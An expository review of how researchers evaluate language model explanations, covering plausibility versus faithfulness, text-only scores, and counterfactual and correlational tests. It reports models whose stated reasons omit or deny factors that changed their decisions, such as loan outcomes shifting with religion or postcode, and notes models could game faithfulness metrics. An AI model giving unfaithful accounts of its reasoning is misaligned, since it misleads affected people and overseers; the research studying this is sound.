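# Measuring the quality of language model explanations beyond surface cues

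## What makes an explanation of a language model good?

A language model is a program that produces text in response to other text. An explanation of a language model is an account of why the model gave a particular answer, and most current models will give reasons for their answers when asked. Researchers judge these explanations by several standards, and an explanation can meet one but fail another.

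In a hypothetical case, a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications. An applicant who earns £28,000 a year asks for £9,000. The model rejects the application, with the explanation that the applicant's income is too low for a loan of that size. A member of staff then resubmits the application, changing only the postcode to one on the other side of town, and the model approves it.

The stated reason is plausible: a loan officer would find it convincing, because lenders do turn people down over income. It is also clear, since anyone can understand it at first reading. It is less faithful, meaning accurate about what produced the answer, because it leaves out the postcode. It is also of doubtful use to the applicant, since someone who believes it will look for a better-paid job when a change of address would have been enough. If the model had named the postcode instead, the explanation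 would have been just as clear and more faithful, but many readers would have thought it a very odd reason to refuse a loan.

The changed decision shows that the postcode mattered, but income may have mattered too. The staff member has therefore found an omission in the explanation, which is less serious than a fabrication.

Real models produce cases much like this one. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed in a single attribute. In one pair, which differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved the other. It didn't cite religion in either response. It discussed the same debt-to-income ratio in both, but treated it as an insurmountable concern when rejecting and as outweighed by good credit when approving. Across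 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

### Probabilities and repeated answers

Saying that the model "would have approved" the other application is a simplification. A language model turns its prompt, the text it receives, into probabilities for what comes next. The program picks a continuation according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If the model gave "refuse" a probability of 80% and "approve" 20% for the loan prompt, about two runs in ten would approve the same application.

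In *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper on evaluating explanations, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's explanations can also vary between runs, and that an edit as small as deleting a comma can change an answer. One flipped decision is therefore weak evidence that the postcode mattered. The bank would need to run the model many times with each postcode, or test many applicants and count the flips in each direction, as Arcuschin and colleagues did.

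Probabilities also show effects that can't be seen from the answer alone. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama 2 70B a sentence about people in a carriage pulled by four horses, and asked whether the sentence supported, contradicted or left open the claim that the horses were scrawny. The model gave "left open" a probability of 75%. When the researchers inserted "joyous" before "horses", it gave a contradiction 94.4%, and explained that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny. The logic is poor, but the explanation names the word that changed the answer. A factor is a piece of information that may influence an answer, like this adjective or the postcode, and a counterfactual is an input with one or more factors changed.

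### Kinds of explanation

A highlight explanation marks the input words that mattered most. Software can compute one by deleting each word in turn and recording how much the probability of the answer changes. If the model refused a loan, the explanation might highlight the postcode.

A self-explanation is an account in ordinary language that the model gives of its own answer. The sentence about income is an example, which the model gave after its decision. In a chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, perhaps comparing monthly income with the repayments. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that researchers introduced chains of thought mainly to improve performance on problems with several steps. Using them as explanations needs a separate justification.

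Models also attach statements of confidence to their answers, such as "I am fairly sure" or "90% certain". Like explanations, these statements describe the model's state and can be accurate or inaccurate about it, even though they give no reasons.

The form of an explanation can mislead readers about where it came from. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) illustrates several forms with one task, predicting a purchase from a review that called the product expensive but of high quality and very useful. A model can explain its prediction with a short chain of thought, a list of the words that supposedly mattered, or a statement that a less favourable review would have changed the prediction. The word list looks just like a computed highlight, but it is a self-explanation, produced without anyone deleting a word or measuring anything.

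### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual reference for the two central terms, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Jacovi and Goldberg warned that researchers often confused the two and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. They wrote that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

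They concluded from the definitions that human ratings cannot measure an explanation's faithfulness, though many evaluations still use them that way. A person who could tell whether the explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Ratings do measure plausibility, which varies with the rater. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning.

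Whether an explanation is factually true is also a separate question. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) lists factual truth among five criteria for explanations, alongside agreement with accepted professional knowledge, and warns against conflating them. The loan applicant does earn £28,000, and the bank's rules may well treat that as too little, but neither point shows that the model applied such a rule.

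An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would get better at knowing when to trust the model, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but they would learn nothing about which parts of the input the model had used.

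This is in tension with Herrewijnen and colleagues' view that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. How far the two conflict depends on what "safely" means. Users of the imaginary highlighter benefit only while neat highlights accompany right answers, and anyone who took the highlights literally and rewrote an application to suit them would be wasting effort. Herrewijnen and colleagues also loosen the requirement by recommending that human decision-makers treat self-explanations as arguments to weigh. An argument can be worth weighing whatever process produced it. But a loan officer who uses the model's text this way is no longer using it to find out why the model refused the application.

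An explanation can also carry the right information but convince nobody. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) considers a system in which one component puts a model's internal activity into words and another reconstructs the activity from those words. The two components could develop a code that preserves the activity perfectly but that no human can read.

Jacovi and Goldberg also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the process behind an answer and loses information, so the two will differ for some inputs. Under a yes-or-no standard, every method fails once someone finds such an input, which doesn't help anyone choose between methods. They asked for ways to establish that an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. If income settles most of the bank's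 decisions and the postcode decides only the borderline ones, "income too low" explains most refusals well but explains this one badly.

They left building such a scale to others. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) find the 2020 framework under-specified in practice and suggest asking whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs.

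### Explanatory and causal faithfulness

When a model writes its reasoning before it answers, the reasoning becomes part of the input from which the model produces the answer. Siegel and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness requires the reasoning to reflect the model's decision-making process. Causal faithfulness, which applies only when the reasoning comes before the answer, also requires the answer to depend on the reasoning, so that editing or removing the reasoning would change the answer.

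In one version of the loan case, the model refuses a loan and, when a clerk asks why, names the postcode. This explanation describes the decision accurately as far as it goes, but the decision cannot have depended on it, because the model wrote it after deciding.

A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning omits a factor that influenced it. Suppose a model reasons before deciding on a loan, and the applicant's postcode leads it to describe an ordinary level of debt as alarming. The model then refuses the loan because of that description. Deleting the paragraph would make the model approve the loan, so the decision depends on the reasoning, but the reasoning never mentions the postcode. The Claude responses that framed the same debt ratio in two opposite ways would fit this pattern if the decisions depended on the reasoning, but Arcuschin and colleagues treated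 the reasoning as an output to inspect and did not test this.

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) added a cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a line reporting that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. For cases where a model switched to that option, they tracked the probability of the final answer after each step of the chain of thought. In small models trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, chains that never acknowledged the cue often still raised the probability of the cued answer. In models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning (training by reward), the probability was generally high from the start and stayed there, even when the chain credited the cue. The experiment tests honesty only about a single planted cue, and a steady probability does not prove that the text had no effect. Still, the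 results are hard to reconcile with any method that treats an answer's dependence on the text as sufficient evidence that the text accurately describes the model's reasoning.

Siegel and colleagues give another reason to distinguish the two. A model might come to use words differently from how people do, through gradual drift or some pressure in training. Its answers could then depend heavily on reasoning that people would misunderstand.

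### Surface cues and the need for proxies

The easiest way to score an explanation is by its wording. A surface cue is a feature of the wording that a program or a reader can score without examining the model, such as a keyword, a hedge or the length of the text. A checklist for loan explanations might award one point for naming income, another for admitting uncertainty and a third for being longer than two sentences. The refusal in the invented case would earn the first point whether income or the postcode had determined the decision. Any text-only score, meaning one computed from only the question, the answer and the explanation, has the same limit.

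Surface cues can also affect tests that examine the model. Siegel and colleagues inserted a word into the input and measured the shift in probabilities, but they used simple word matching to check whether the explanation mentioned that word. They acknowledge that this check would not penalize an illogical explanation that contained the right words. A keyword can even appear in a statement denying that the factor mattered. Grok 4.1 Fast, one of the models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested, mentioned demographic details in loan decisions and dismissed them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for naming influential factors. They also monitored the length of the explanations and the share of words copied from the prompt, in case the models learned to pass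 the word check by writing more or copying the prompt.

Comparing an explanation with the model's true process would avoid these problems, if anyone could write that process down. A developer can record every number a model computes while producing a refusal, but it is hard to turn billions of numbers into a statement such as "the postcode tipped the decision". Two leading research groups working on this problem have lowered their ambitions. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models towards more immediate problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic. Lindsey also warned that models now do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning, and cited Claude Mythos 5.2 as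 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

Researchers also cannot rely on a model's own account of how it reached an answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model produces its self-explanation by the same process as any other text, with no access to a record of how it reached the answer. They add that asking for an explanation may change the model's decision.

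Every measure of faithfulness is a proxy because it tests something observable that should accompany faithfulness if certain assumptions hold. Cheah and colleagues state their assumptions explicitly. They change one factor, check whether the decision changes, and use that observable influence as a proxy for the internal computation.

In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) object to testing an explanation by changing the model's input. They argue that this treats the model as a black box, and that the model may base its new answer on some other part of the text. If a loan applicant's postcode is changed, for example, the model might give more weight to the applicant's job. The researchers cite an earlier argument by Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank that such tests measure only self-consistency, which is whether a model's outputs agree with one another.

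Siegel and colleagues had already answered the objection that such tests measure only self-consistency. If changing the input shifts the model's probabilities, they argue, then the model's reasoning in that context depends on what was changed. That seems right, and it is enough to show that the bank model's explanation left out the postcode, though not how the model used it. They also doubt that examining a model's internal activity is automatically safer. One well-known method used this activity to detect when a model gave an answer it "knew" to be untrue, but later researchers found that the method often picked up features unrelated to knowledge. Siegel and colleagues expect that a robust measurement may need both kinds of test.

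## What can the text of an explanation show by itself?

The proxies for faithfulness that need the least compute use only text. The bank could calculate such a score for every refusal in its files without running the model again.

### Comparing, rating and counting

Some scores compare the model's explanation with one that a person wrote for the same question. METEOR counts shared words. Suppose a loan officer wrote "income too low for this loan" and the model wrote "the income is too low for a loan". Five words match, so the precision is five out of the model's eight words and the recall is five out of the officer's six. METEOR takes a harmonic mean of the two, and it also matches words that share a stem, such as "lend" and "lending". BERTScore compares words by meaning. A language model called BERT turns each word into a list of numbers, and words with similar uses get similar lists, so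 "salary" can match "income".

Both scores are poor measures of faithfulness because they compare the model's explanation with the officer's reasons, which may not be the model's. A model that truthfully answered "the postcode" would score close to zero.

Scores for similarity of meaning can also be high for texts that have nothing in common. In *LExT*, a framework for scoring medical explanations, Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025) compared BERT's representations of whole explanations. A blank explanation scored 0.31 against an expert's reason for giving morphine, and a garbled passage about a testbed and a chat session scored 0.88 against a note on treating rib fractures. The researchers then weighted the score by the share of the explanation's medical terms that also appeared in the expert's text, which reduced the garbled passage's score to zero.

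Ratings don't need a reference text. *FaithLens* (2025) presents a program that detects claims unsupported by a source document and explains its verdicts. Other language models rated the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, and three students compared explanations on the same criteria for 120 samples. The paper uses "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the source document, and none of the three ratings concerns how the program reached its verdict. Asking a model judge to rate faithfulness may not help, because judges often apply their own reading of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions, according to research reviewed in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025).

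Other scores count phrases. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, published lists of phrases that a program searches for in chains of thought. The phrases mark self-correction ("wait", "scratch that"), hedging ("perhaps", "I suspect", "around") and gaps in knowledge ("I don't know", "unclear"). They used the counts to compare training methods on competition mathematics, and found that training for correct answers alone markedly reduced self-correction. They did not offer the counts as a measure of faithfulness. The matching is also crude, since a sentence about walking "around" a circle would count as a hedge.

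In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash pick out the hedges instead. They told it to exclude phrases such as "high risk", which describe a situation rather than the writer's doubt. They too compared chains of thought before and after training, in this case training to infer the best explanation for a set of observations. The average rose from 0.87 hedges per chain to 1.37. But the researchers kept hedge counts out of the training reward, because a model could raise them by hedging excessively without reasoning any better. Counts of causal words such as "because" have the same weakness. A hedge count also doesn't show whether the model was in fact unsure.

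### Same text, different reasons

Two banks could use different models that both refuse the application from the person who earns £28,000, and both write that the income is too low for a loan of that size. The first model's decision might depend on income and stay the same if the postcode changes, while the second's depends on the postcode. The same explanation would then be faithful to the first model and unfaithful to the second.

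A text-only score depends only on the question, the answer and the explanation. All three are the same at both banks, so the score must be the same too. But the explanation should get a high mark at the first bank and a low mark at the second, so one score can't be right for both. A better judge or a longer checklist doesn't solve this, because the text doesn't contain the missing information about the model. The example is invented, but researchers can create such pairs by editing a model so that it reaches the same answers in a different way.

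This argument shows that text cannot establish faithfulness, but text might still provide evidence of it. Faithful explanations might generally read differently from unfaithful ones, in which case a score based on the text could detect the difference.

Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, tested this with deliberately unfaithful explanations. A classifier decided whether a picture supported, contradicted or left open a sentence. A separate program then wrote an explanation from the picture, the sentence and the classifier's answer. To produce bad explanations, the researchers gave this program only one of these three inputs. An explanation written from the sentence alone, for example, cannot draw on the picture or the classifier's answer.

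| What the explanation writer received | BERTScore | METEOR | Measure that queries the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, sentence and answer | 0.888 | 0.245 | 0.126 |
| Sentence only | 0.885 | 0.233 | −0.200 |
| Picture only | 0.869 | 0.120 | −0.055 |
| Answer only | 0.865 | 0.097 | −0.245 |

BERTScore rated the complete explanations highest, but the best and worst rows differ by only 0.023. METEOR scores fell by at least half when the writer had only the picture or only the answer. They barely changed when the writer had only the sentence, probably because the writer could reuse its words. The measure in the last column, which the researchers designed, rewrites the sentence according to the explanation's logic and checks whether the classifier responds as expected. It separated the complete explanations from all the others.

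This was a test of gross failures. The complete explanations also came from a separate program, and nobody knows how faithful they were. At least one purpose-built measure failed the test. It checks how well an observer can predict the classifier's answer from the explanation, and it scored explanations written from the answer alone higher (0.068) than the complete ones (0.047).

### When correlation is enough

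A correlation is enough for some of the bank's purposes. If the bank ran experiments on a thousand refusals and found that a text-only score agreed with most of the results, it could use the score to decide which other refusals to examine first. It would still have to run the experiments to find the correlation, and repeat them whenever the correlation might have changed.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested how well model judges could choose the better of two answers about an image. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers balanced the data so that the more informative answer was wrong in half the pairs, accuracy dropped to slightly above chance. A judge that ignored the image and always picked the more informative answer would have scored about 68% on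 the first set and 50% on the second. The judges looked competent mainly because the more informative answer was usually correct in the original data.

The experiment concerned correct answers, but a text-only score for faithfulness would rely on the same kind of regularity. The bank's correlation could disappear if the bank received more borderline applications, where the postcode matters more, or if the developer updated the model. This would be especially likely if the developer trained the model to score well. Even a stable correlation would not establish whether the explanation given to one refused applicant was the actual reason.

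### Asking an explanation to answer its own questions

The LExT framework's faithfulness score averages three sub-scores. One of them, Question Answer Generation, relies almost entirely on the explanation's text. A large language model writes several questions based on the explanation. The model that gave the explanation then receives each question along with the explanation and states whether the explanation answers it. The sub-score is the fraction of questions judged answerable.

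For the refused loan, the questions might be "What was wrong with the application?" and "What was the income too low for?" The explanation answers both, so it gets full marks whether income or the postcode decided the case. "The postcode is in the wrong area" could get full marks too. The procedure runs the model, so it isn't strictly text-only, but it uses the model only to read the finished explanation. It never goes back to the loan decision, and any other competent reader could replace the model. It comes closer to measuring whether an explanation is clear and self-contained.

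The six small models that Shailya and colleagues tested scored low, between 0.11 and 0.21 on cases about pain treatment and between 0.15 and 0.51 on biomedical research questions. Since the questions used for scoring came from the explanations, the low scores probably reflect garbled explanations or models that were poor at recognizing an answer. The researchers did find that some models often wrote text unrelated to the question.

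The other two sub-scores test the model's behaviour more directly. For one, a large model rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer, and the researchers check whether the original model switches to that answer. For the other, they delete keywords that the model called important and check whether it recognizes that it no longer has enough information. Because the faithfulness score averages all three, an explanation can earn part of it by being easy to quiz.

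Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) reused the LExT score in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, with five questions per explanation, and compared it with a second measure of faithfulness. The second measure closely resembles one of LExT's own components, because both involve rewriting the explanation to support another answer and checking whether the model follows. The two measures still disagreed on about half of the explanations. Some of the disagreement arose because the researchers turned the LExT score into a yes-or-no label, with the cut-off at the 75th percentile of each dataset. They concluded that no single metric should count as the ground truth.

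### What sways people and model judges

Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, studied a film recommender that records its route to each suggestion, such as from *Interstellar* through the drama category to *Dark Water*. A language model wrote 18 versions of the explanations, some from the recorded route and others from little more than the film's name. Then 216 people and 14 language models rated the explanations on six qualities, including transparency and persuasiveness. The models and the people ranked the explanations in a moderately similar order, but their actual ratings agreed poorly. Neither group reliably noticed content that wasn't factual.

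Earlier studies cited in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* found that model judges often favour longer answers. This doesn't prove bias, because a longer answer may contain more information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from information by having five model judges compare original answers with versions padded with filler and with versions cut short. A judge that favoured length alone would choose the longer answer in both comparisons. Claude tended to mark down the padded answers, and it preferred the complete answer to the cut one 96% of the time. All five judges could recognize completeness, so a preference for length is not inevitable in a model judge.

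A plausible explanation can make a model less likely to reject a wrong answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge answers to 180 questions about images. Of the answers, 96 were wrong. For each image, question and answer, the researchers varied only the explanation. The judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers with no explanation, 29.7% with a plain justification and 28.6% with a chain of thought.

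The judges also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3% with a plain justification. They had become more lenient, but their ability to tell right from wrong showed no clear change on average. Overall accuracy therefore fell by less than two percentage points, so someone who looked only at accuracy could easily have missed the problem. Extra text alone didn't cause the leniency, since generic filler made the judges slightly stricter and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

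Style had little effect in the same experiment. Cai and colleagues generated arguments with 41 persuasion techniques and had three models rate how rhetorical each technique was. The ratings didn't correlate with how much each technique reduced the rejection of wrong answers. Threats, rated the most rhetorical, reduced it by 15.2 points, and dense information, rated the least rhetorical, reduced it by 14.4. This suggests that removing emphatic language from explanations wouldn't make model judges much safer, although the experiment didn't directly test a confident tone. Wardatzky and colleagues, however, cite an earlier study of recommendations written in six tones, including humorous and formal, in which the effect on human readers depended on the user and the subject.

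People can also be misled by explanations they like. In the user study in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who found a reasoning trace or its summary helpful tended to conclude that the answer was correct, and they became worse at spotting wrong answers. Participants who found the explanations unhelpful did better, partly because most of the answers with unhelpful explanations were wrong, so distrusting them was usually right.

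Those studies asked whether raters accepted an answer or liked an explanation. Interviews in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) are more relevant to faithfulness. Nine participants thought ChatGPT's responses included somewhat faithful accounts of how it reached its answers. Some pointed to citations, and others to the step-by-step layout common in answers to math questions. Three participants, all knowledgeable about language models, strongly rejected the idea. Citations and numbered steps are surface cues, and a model can produce both regardless of how it reached its answer.

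### Errors that a reader can catch

A reader can tell from the text alone whether an explanation is clear, whether it answers the question and whether it contradicts itself. If the bank's model writes that the applicant can comfortably afford the repayments and then refuses the loan because they are unaffordable, a reader can see the contradiction without running the model again.

Checking an explanation against the input can also reveal what it leaves out. Salimi and colleagues had a model judge list every detail in a problem and mark whether the reasoning explicitly connected it to the conclusion. Their evidence-coverage score is the share of details that were connected. An explanation that used only the applicant's income, from an application with four details, would score 25%. The researchers then trained models with a reward that combined this score with scores for correct answers and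 for reasoning from evidence towards a conclusion. Coverage rose from 33.1% to 52.9% in the model whose reasoning they analysed. All four models they trained were also more accurate on all 11 new tasks than models trained on correctness alone, by an average of 2.7 points.

A text-only score can be useful even if it doesn't measure faithfulness. A low coverage score would prompt the bank to ask why the explanation never mentions the postcode. It wouldn't show that the postcode affected the decision, and most details in an application probably don't.

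Invented facts are also worth checking for. If the explanation mentions two missed payments and the application records none, a careful reader with both documents can catch the error, although the film study suggests that many readers won't. The explanation is then false about the applicant, but it may still be faithful, because the model could have misread the application as showing missed payments and refused the loan for that reason.

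## Does naming a factor show that the model used it?

A bank's refusal letter does not show whether its model used the applicant's postcode, but anyone with access to the model can test this by changing the postcode and running the model again. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into an automatic test, and several later measures were designed to correct the test's flaws.

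### The counterfactual test

A program inserts a word into the model's input and runs the model again. If the answer changes, the program searches the new explanation for the inserted word and counts the explanation as unfaithful if the word is missing. If the answer stays the same, the program ignores the trial.

In one trial, a model read a description of a man in a black suit playing an instrument in a symphony. It had to decide what this implied about the sentence "A tall person in a suit". It answered that the description left the matter open, because not all men are tall. The researchers then changed "suit" to "blue suit" in the sentence, and the model switched to "contradiction". The new answer was reasonable, since the suit was black, but the model's explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which is false and doesn't mention the colour.

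The researchers trained small models to imitate human explanations on three tasks: judging pairs of sentences like this one, answering common-sense questions, and spotting which of two sentences violates common sense. Some of the inserted words were random adjectives and adverbs. Others came from a second model, trained to find insertions that would change the answer. Using both sources, they found an unfaithful explanation for up to 37% of the sentence pairs, 59% of the common-sense questions and 52% of the items with a nonsensical sentence.

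These percentages don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful in general. The program tried several words in several places and needed only one failure per input, so a longer search would probably have found failures on more inputs. Each failure also concerns only a word that the researchers added. They acknowledge that an explanation that omits the word may still describe other reasons correctly, and that a model that passed every trial could still give unfaithful explanations.

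The same paper also tests explanations by turning them into new inputs. In one trial, a model correctly chose "Monkeys have long necks" over "Giraffes have long necks" as the sentence that violates common sense, and explained that monkeys have short necks. The researchers then replaced the giraffe sentence with this explanation. When the model compared "Monkeys have short necks" with "Monkeys have long necks", it chose the first as nonsensical, so its stated reason was not enough to produce its original answer. Reversals like this occurred in 23% to 40% of the items, depending on how the researchers had trained the model. The method works only when a program can turn the explanation into a new input, which was impossible for the common-sense questions.

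The insertion test has been the more influential of the two. Sun used it in 2026 to compare new explanation models, although other researchers had already shown that a model could easily pass it.

### Copying the whole input

Suppose the bank's model ended every refusal by listing everything in the application, including the applicant's age, income, job, postcode and existing debts. The explanation would always contain whichever word had changed the decision. The counterfactual test would therefore detect no unfaithful explanations, even though applicants would learn nothing about why the model had refused them.

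In 2024, Siegel and colleagues pointed out that copying the input as the explanation always gives a perfect score. They proved a stronger version in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), using a hypothetical model that answers at random and repeats its input as the explanation. Its answer often changes by chance after a word is inserted, and the explanation always includes that word, so the model gets a perfect score even though its explanations have no connection with its answers.

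Naming a factor is not enough to show that the model used it. Explanations are informative only if they name influential factors more often than factors that made no difference. To check this, researchers need the trials that the original test leaves out, which show how often the model names a word that had no effect.

The original test also treats influence as all or nothing. An inserted word that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% may change the model's preferred answer and so count as influential. A word that raises it from 1% to 49% has a much larger effect but counts as not influential, because the preferred answer stays the same.

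### Correlating influence with mention

Siegel and colleagues addressed both problems with the correlational counterfactual test. They measure a word's impact by the total variation distance between the model's answer probabilities before and after the insertion. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, the distance is

TVD = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum runs over the possible answers x. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to answers that previously had none.

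In the joyous horses example, "left open" fell from 75.0% to 4.9%, "contradicted" rose from 23.6% to 94.4%, and "supported" stayed at 0.1%. The distance is ½ × (0.701 + 0.708), or about 0.70.

The program then records whether the new explanation mentions the word, as 1 or 0. Over many insertions, the score is the Pearson correlation between impact I and mention M:

r = Σ (I − mean I)(M − mean M) / √[Σ (I − mean I)² × Σ (M − mean M)²].

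The measure ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose the bank inserts four words, one at a time, and the explanations mention only the two with the largest impacts.

| Inserted word | Impact | Impact minus mean | Mention | Mention minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seasonal | 0.7 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.175 |
| overdrawn | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| tidy | 0.1 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| blue | 0.1 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.125 |

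The products add up to 0.5. The squared deviations add up to 0.27 for impact and 1 for mention, so the denominator is √(0.27 × 1), or about 0.52. The correlation is therefore about 0.96. No other pattern of mentions would give a higher correlation for these impacts. If the explanations mentioned "seasonal" and "tidy" instead, the correlation would fall to 0.19.

If the explanations mention all four words, every mention value equals the mean. The numerator and denominator are then both zero, so the correlation is undefined. A model that copies its input therefore no longer gets a perfect score. In a large sample where mentions vary but are unrelated to impact, the correlation will be close to zero.

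Like any correlation, the score describes a whole set of trials and not a particular applicant's letter.

### What happened with Llama 2

Siegel and colleagues applied both tests to the Llama 2 models. They gave each model 20 worked examples with human explanations, then inserted random adjectives and adverbs into new questions. The table shows the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, when it answered before explaining.

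| Task | Answer-changing words left out of the explanation (lower is better) | Correlation of impact and mention (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Common-sense questions (ECQA) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Nonsensical sentences (ComVE) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The explanations for ECQA looked best on the original test and worst on the new one. The human explanations for this task are long because they justify the right option and refute each of the others. The model imitated them by repeating large parts of the question, so it mentioned most of the inserted words whether or not they had affected its answer. This copying distorted a comparison between ordinary datasets, even though nobody had trained the model to exploit the counterfactual test.

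Llama 2 is now several generations old, so these results are useful mainly for what they show about the two tests.

### More models and longer explanations

In the 2025 follow-up, Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions for each of the same three tasks. They also tried a simpler correlation, the phi-CCT, which records only whether the model's preferred answer changed. Across models and prompts, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in the original correlation, while the original counterfactual test accounted for only 9%. The size of the probability shifts therefore made little difference to overall scores. This makes the phi-CCT useful for testing commercial models, whose developers don't always reveal the probabilities.

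The follow-up also found a weakness in the correlation, which is that short explanations tend to score better. Most random insertions don't change the model's answer. On the nonsensical-sentence task, only 1.4% changed the answer of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. When influential words are this rare, mentioning irrelevant words lowers the correlation far more than omitting influential ones does.

Under the researchers' formula, the choice of which words to insert can change whether long or short explanations score higher, even if the rates at which they mention influential and irrelevant words stay the same. Suppose a model's long explanations mention 80% of influential words and 20% of irrelevant ones, while its short explanations mention 40% and 2%. If half of the inserted words are influential, the long explanations score 0.60 and the short ones 0.47. If only 1.4% are influential, the long explanations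 score 0.17 and the short ones 0.28.

To avoid this, they proposed F-AUROC. They asked for explanations at several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plotted the share of influential words mentioned against the share of irrelevant words mentioned. The area under the curve is 0.5 if mentions carry no information about influence and 1 if they separate the two kinds of word perfectly. This area doesn't depend on how rare influential words are. Within each model family, larger models scored higher.

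That result is encouraging, but it may have little to do with self-knowledge. A capable model may solve a common-sense task in much the way a person would. If it has also learned to write explanations that people find plausible, those explanations will tend to be accurate even without any process for reporting how the model reached its answer. The researchers raise this possibility themselves and warn that their tasks involve little conflict between what sounds good and what is true. Auditors are more interested in cases where the model's real reason would look bad.

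Even a large model can omit a decisive word from its explanation on an easy task. Qwen 2.5 72B read about an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and had to say whether the man was outdoors. It gave "supported" a probability of 0.2%, explaining that he might have been sweeping inside. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", the probability rose to 93.8%. The model now explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, an inference it had rejected before the change, and didn't mention the building's colour.

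### Training a model to name what changed its answer

Cheah and colleagues, who rewarded models for naming influential factors, found that detecting an influence and disclosing it are separate skills. They first trained the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The correlation between these answers and the truth rose from around zero to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But when the same models explained their decisions, they often failed to mention the influence or wrote that the word had not affected them.

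Rewarding the explanations directly worked better. The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned an influential word or left out an irrelevant one, and 0 otherwise. The phi-CCT reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen on new examples of the same kind. The explanations became shorter, but the researchers found no increase in copying from the prompt.

The skill transferred poorly to other kinds of influence. Llama trained only on random words scored 0.18 on inputs containing hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Qwen showed no transfer in this direction, and neither model showed any from hints to random words. A bank that trained its model to disclose the effect of inserted adjectives would therefore have little reason to expect it to disclose the effect of a postcode.

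The gains themselves are also uncertain. Before training began, the researchers determined which words were influential, and they didn't update those labels. The models' decisions may have drifted towards the old labels during training, which would raise the score without making the explanations more candid.

### From words to concepts

People usually want to know whether a model was influenced by a concept such as age, income or gender, rather than by a single word like "greyish". An input may express such a concept in many ways, so *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests whole concepts.

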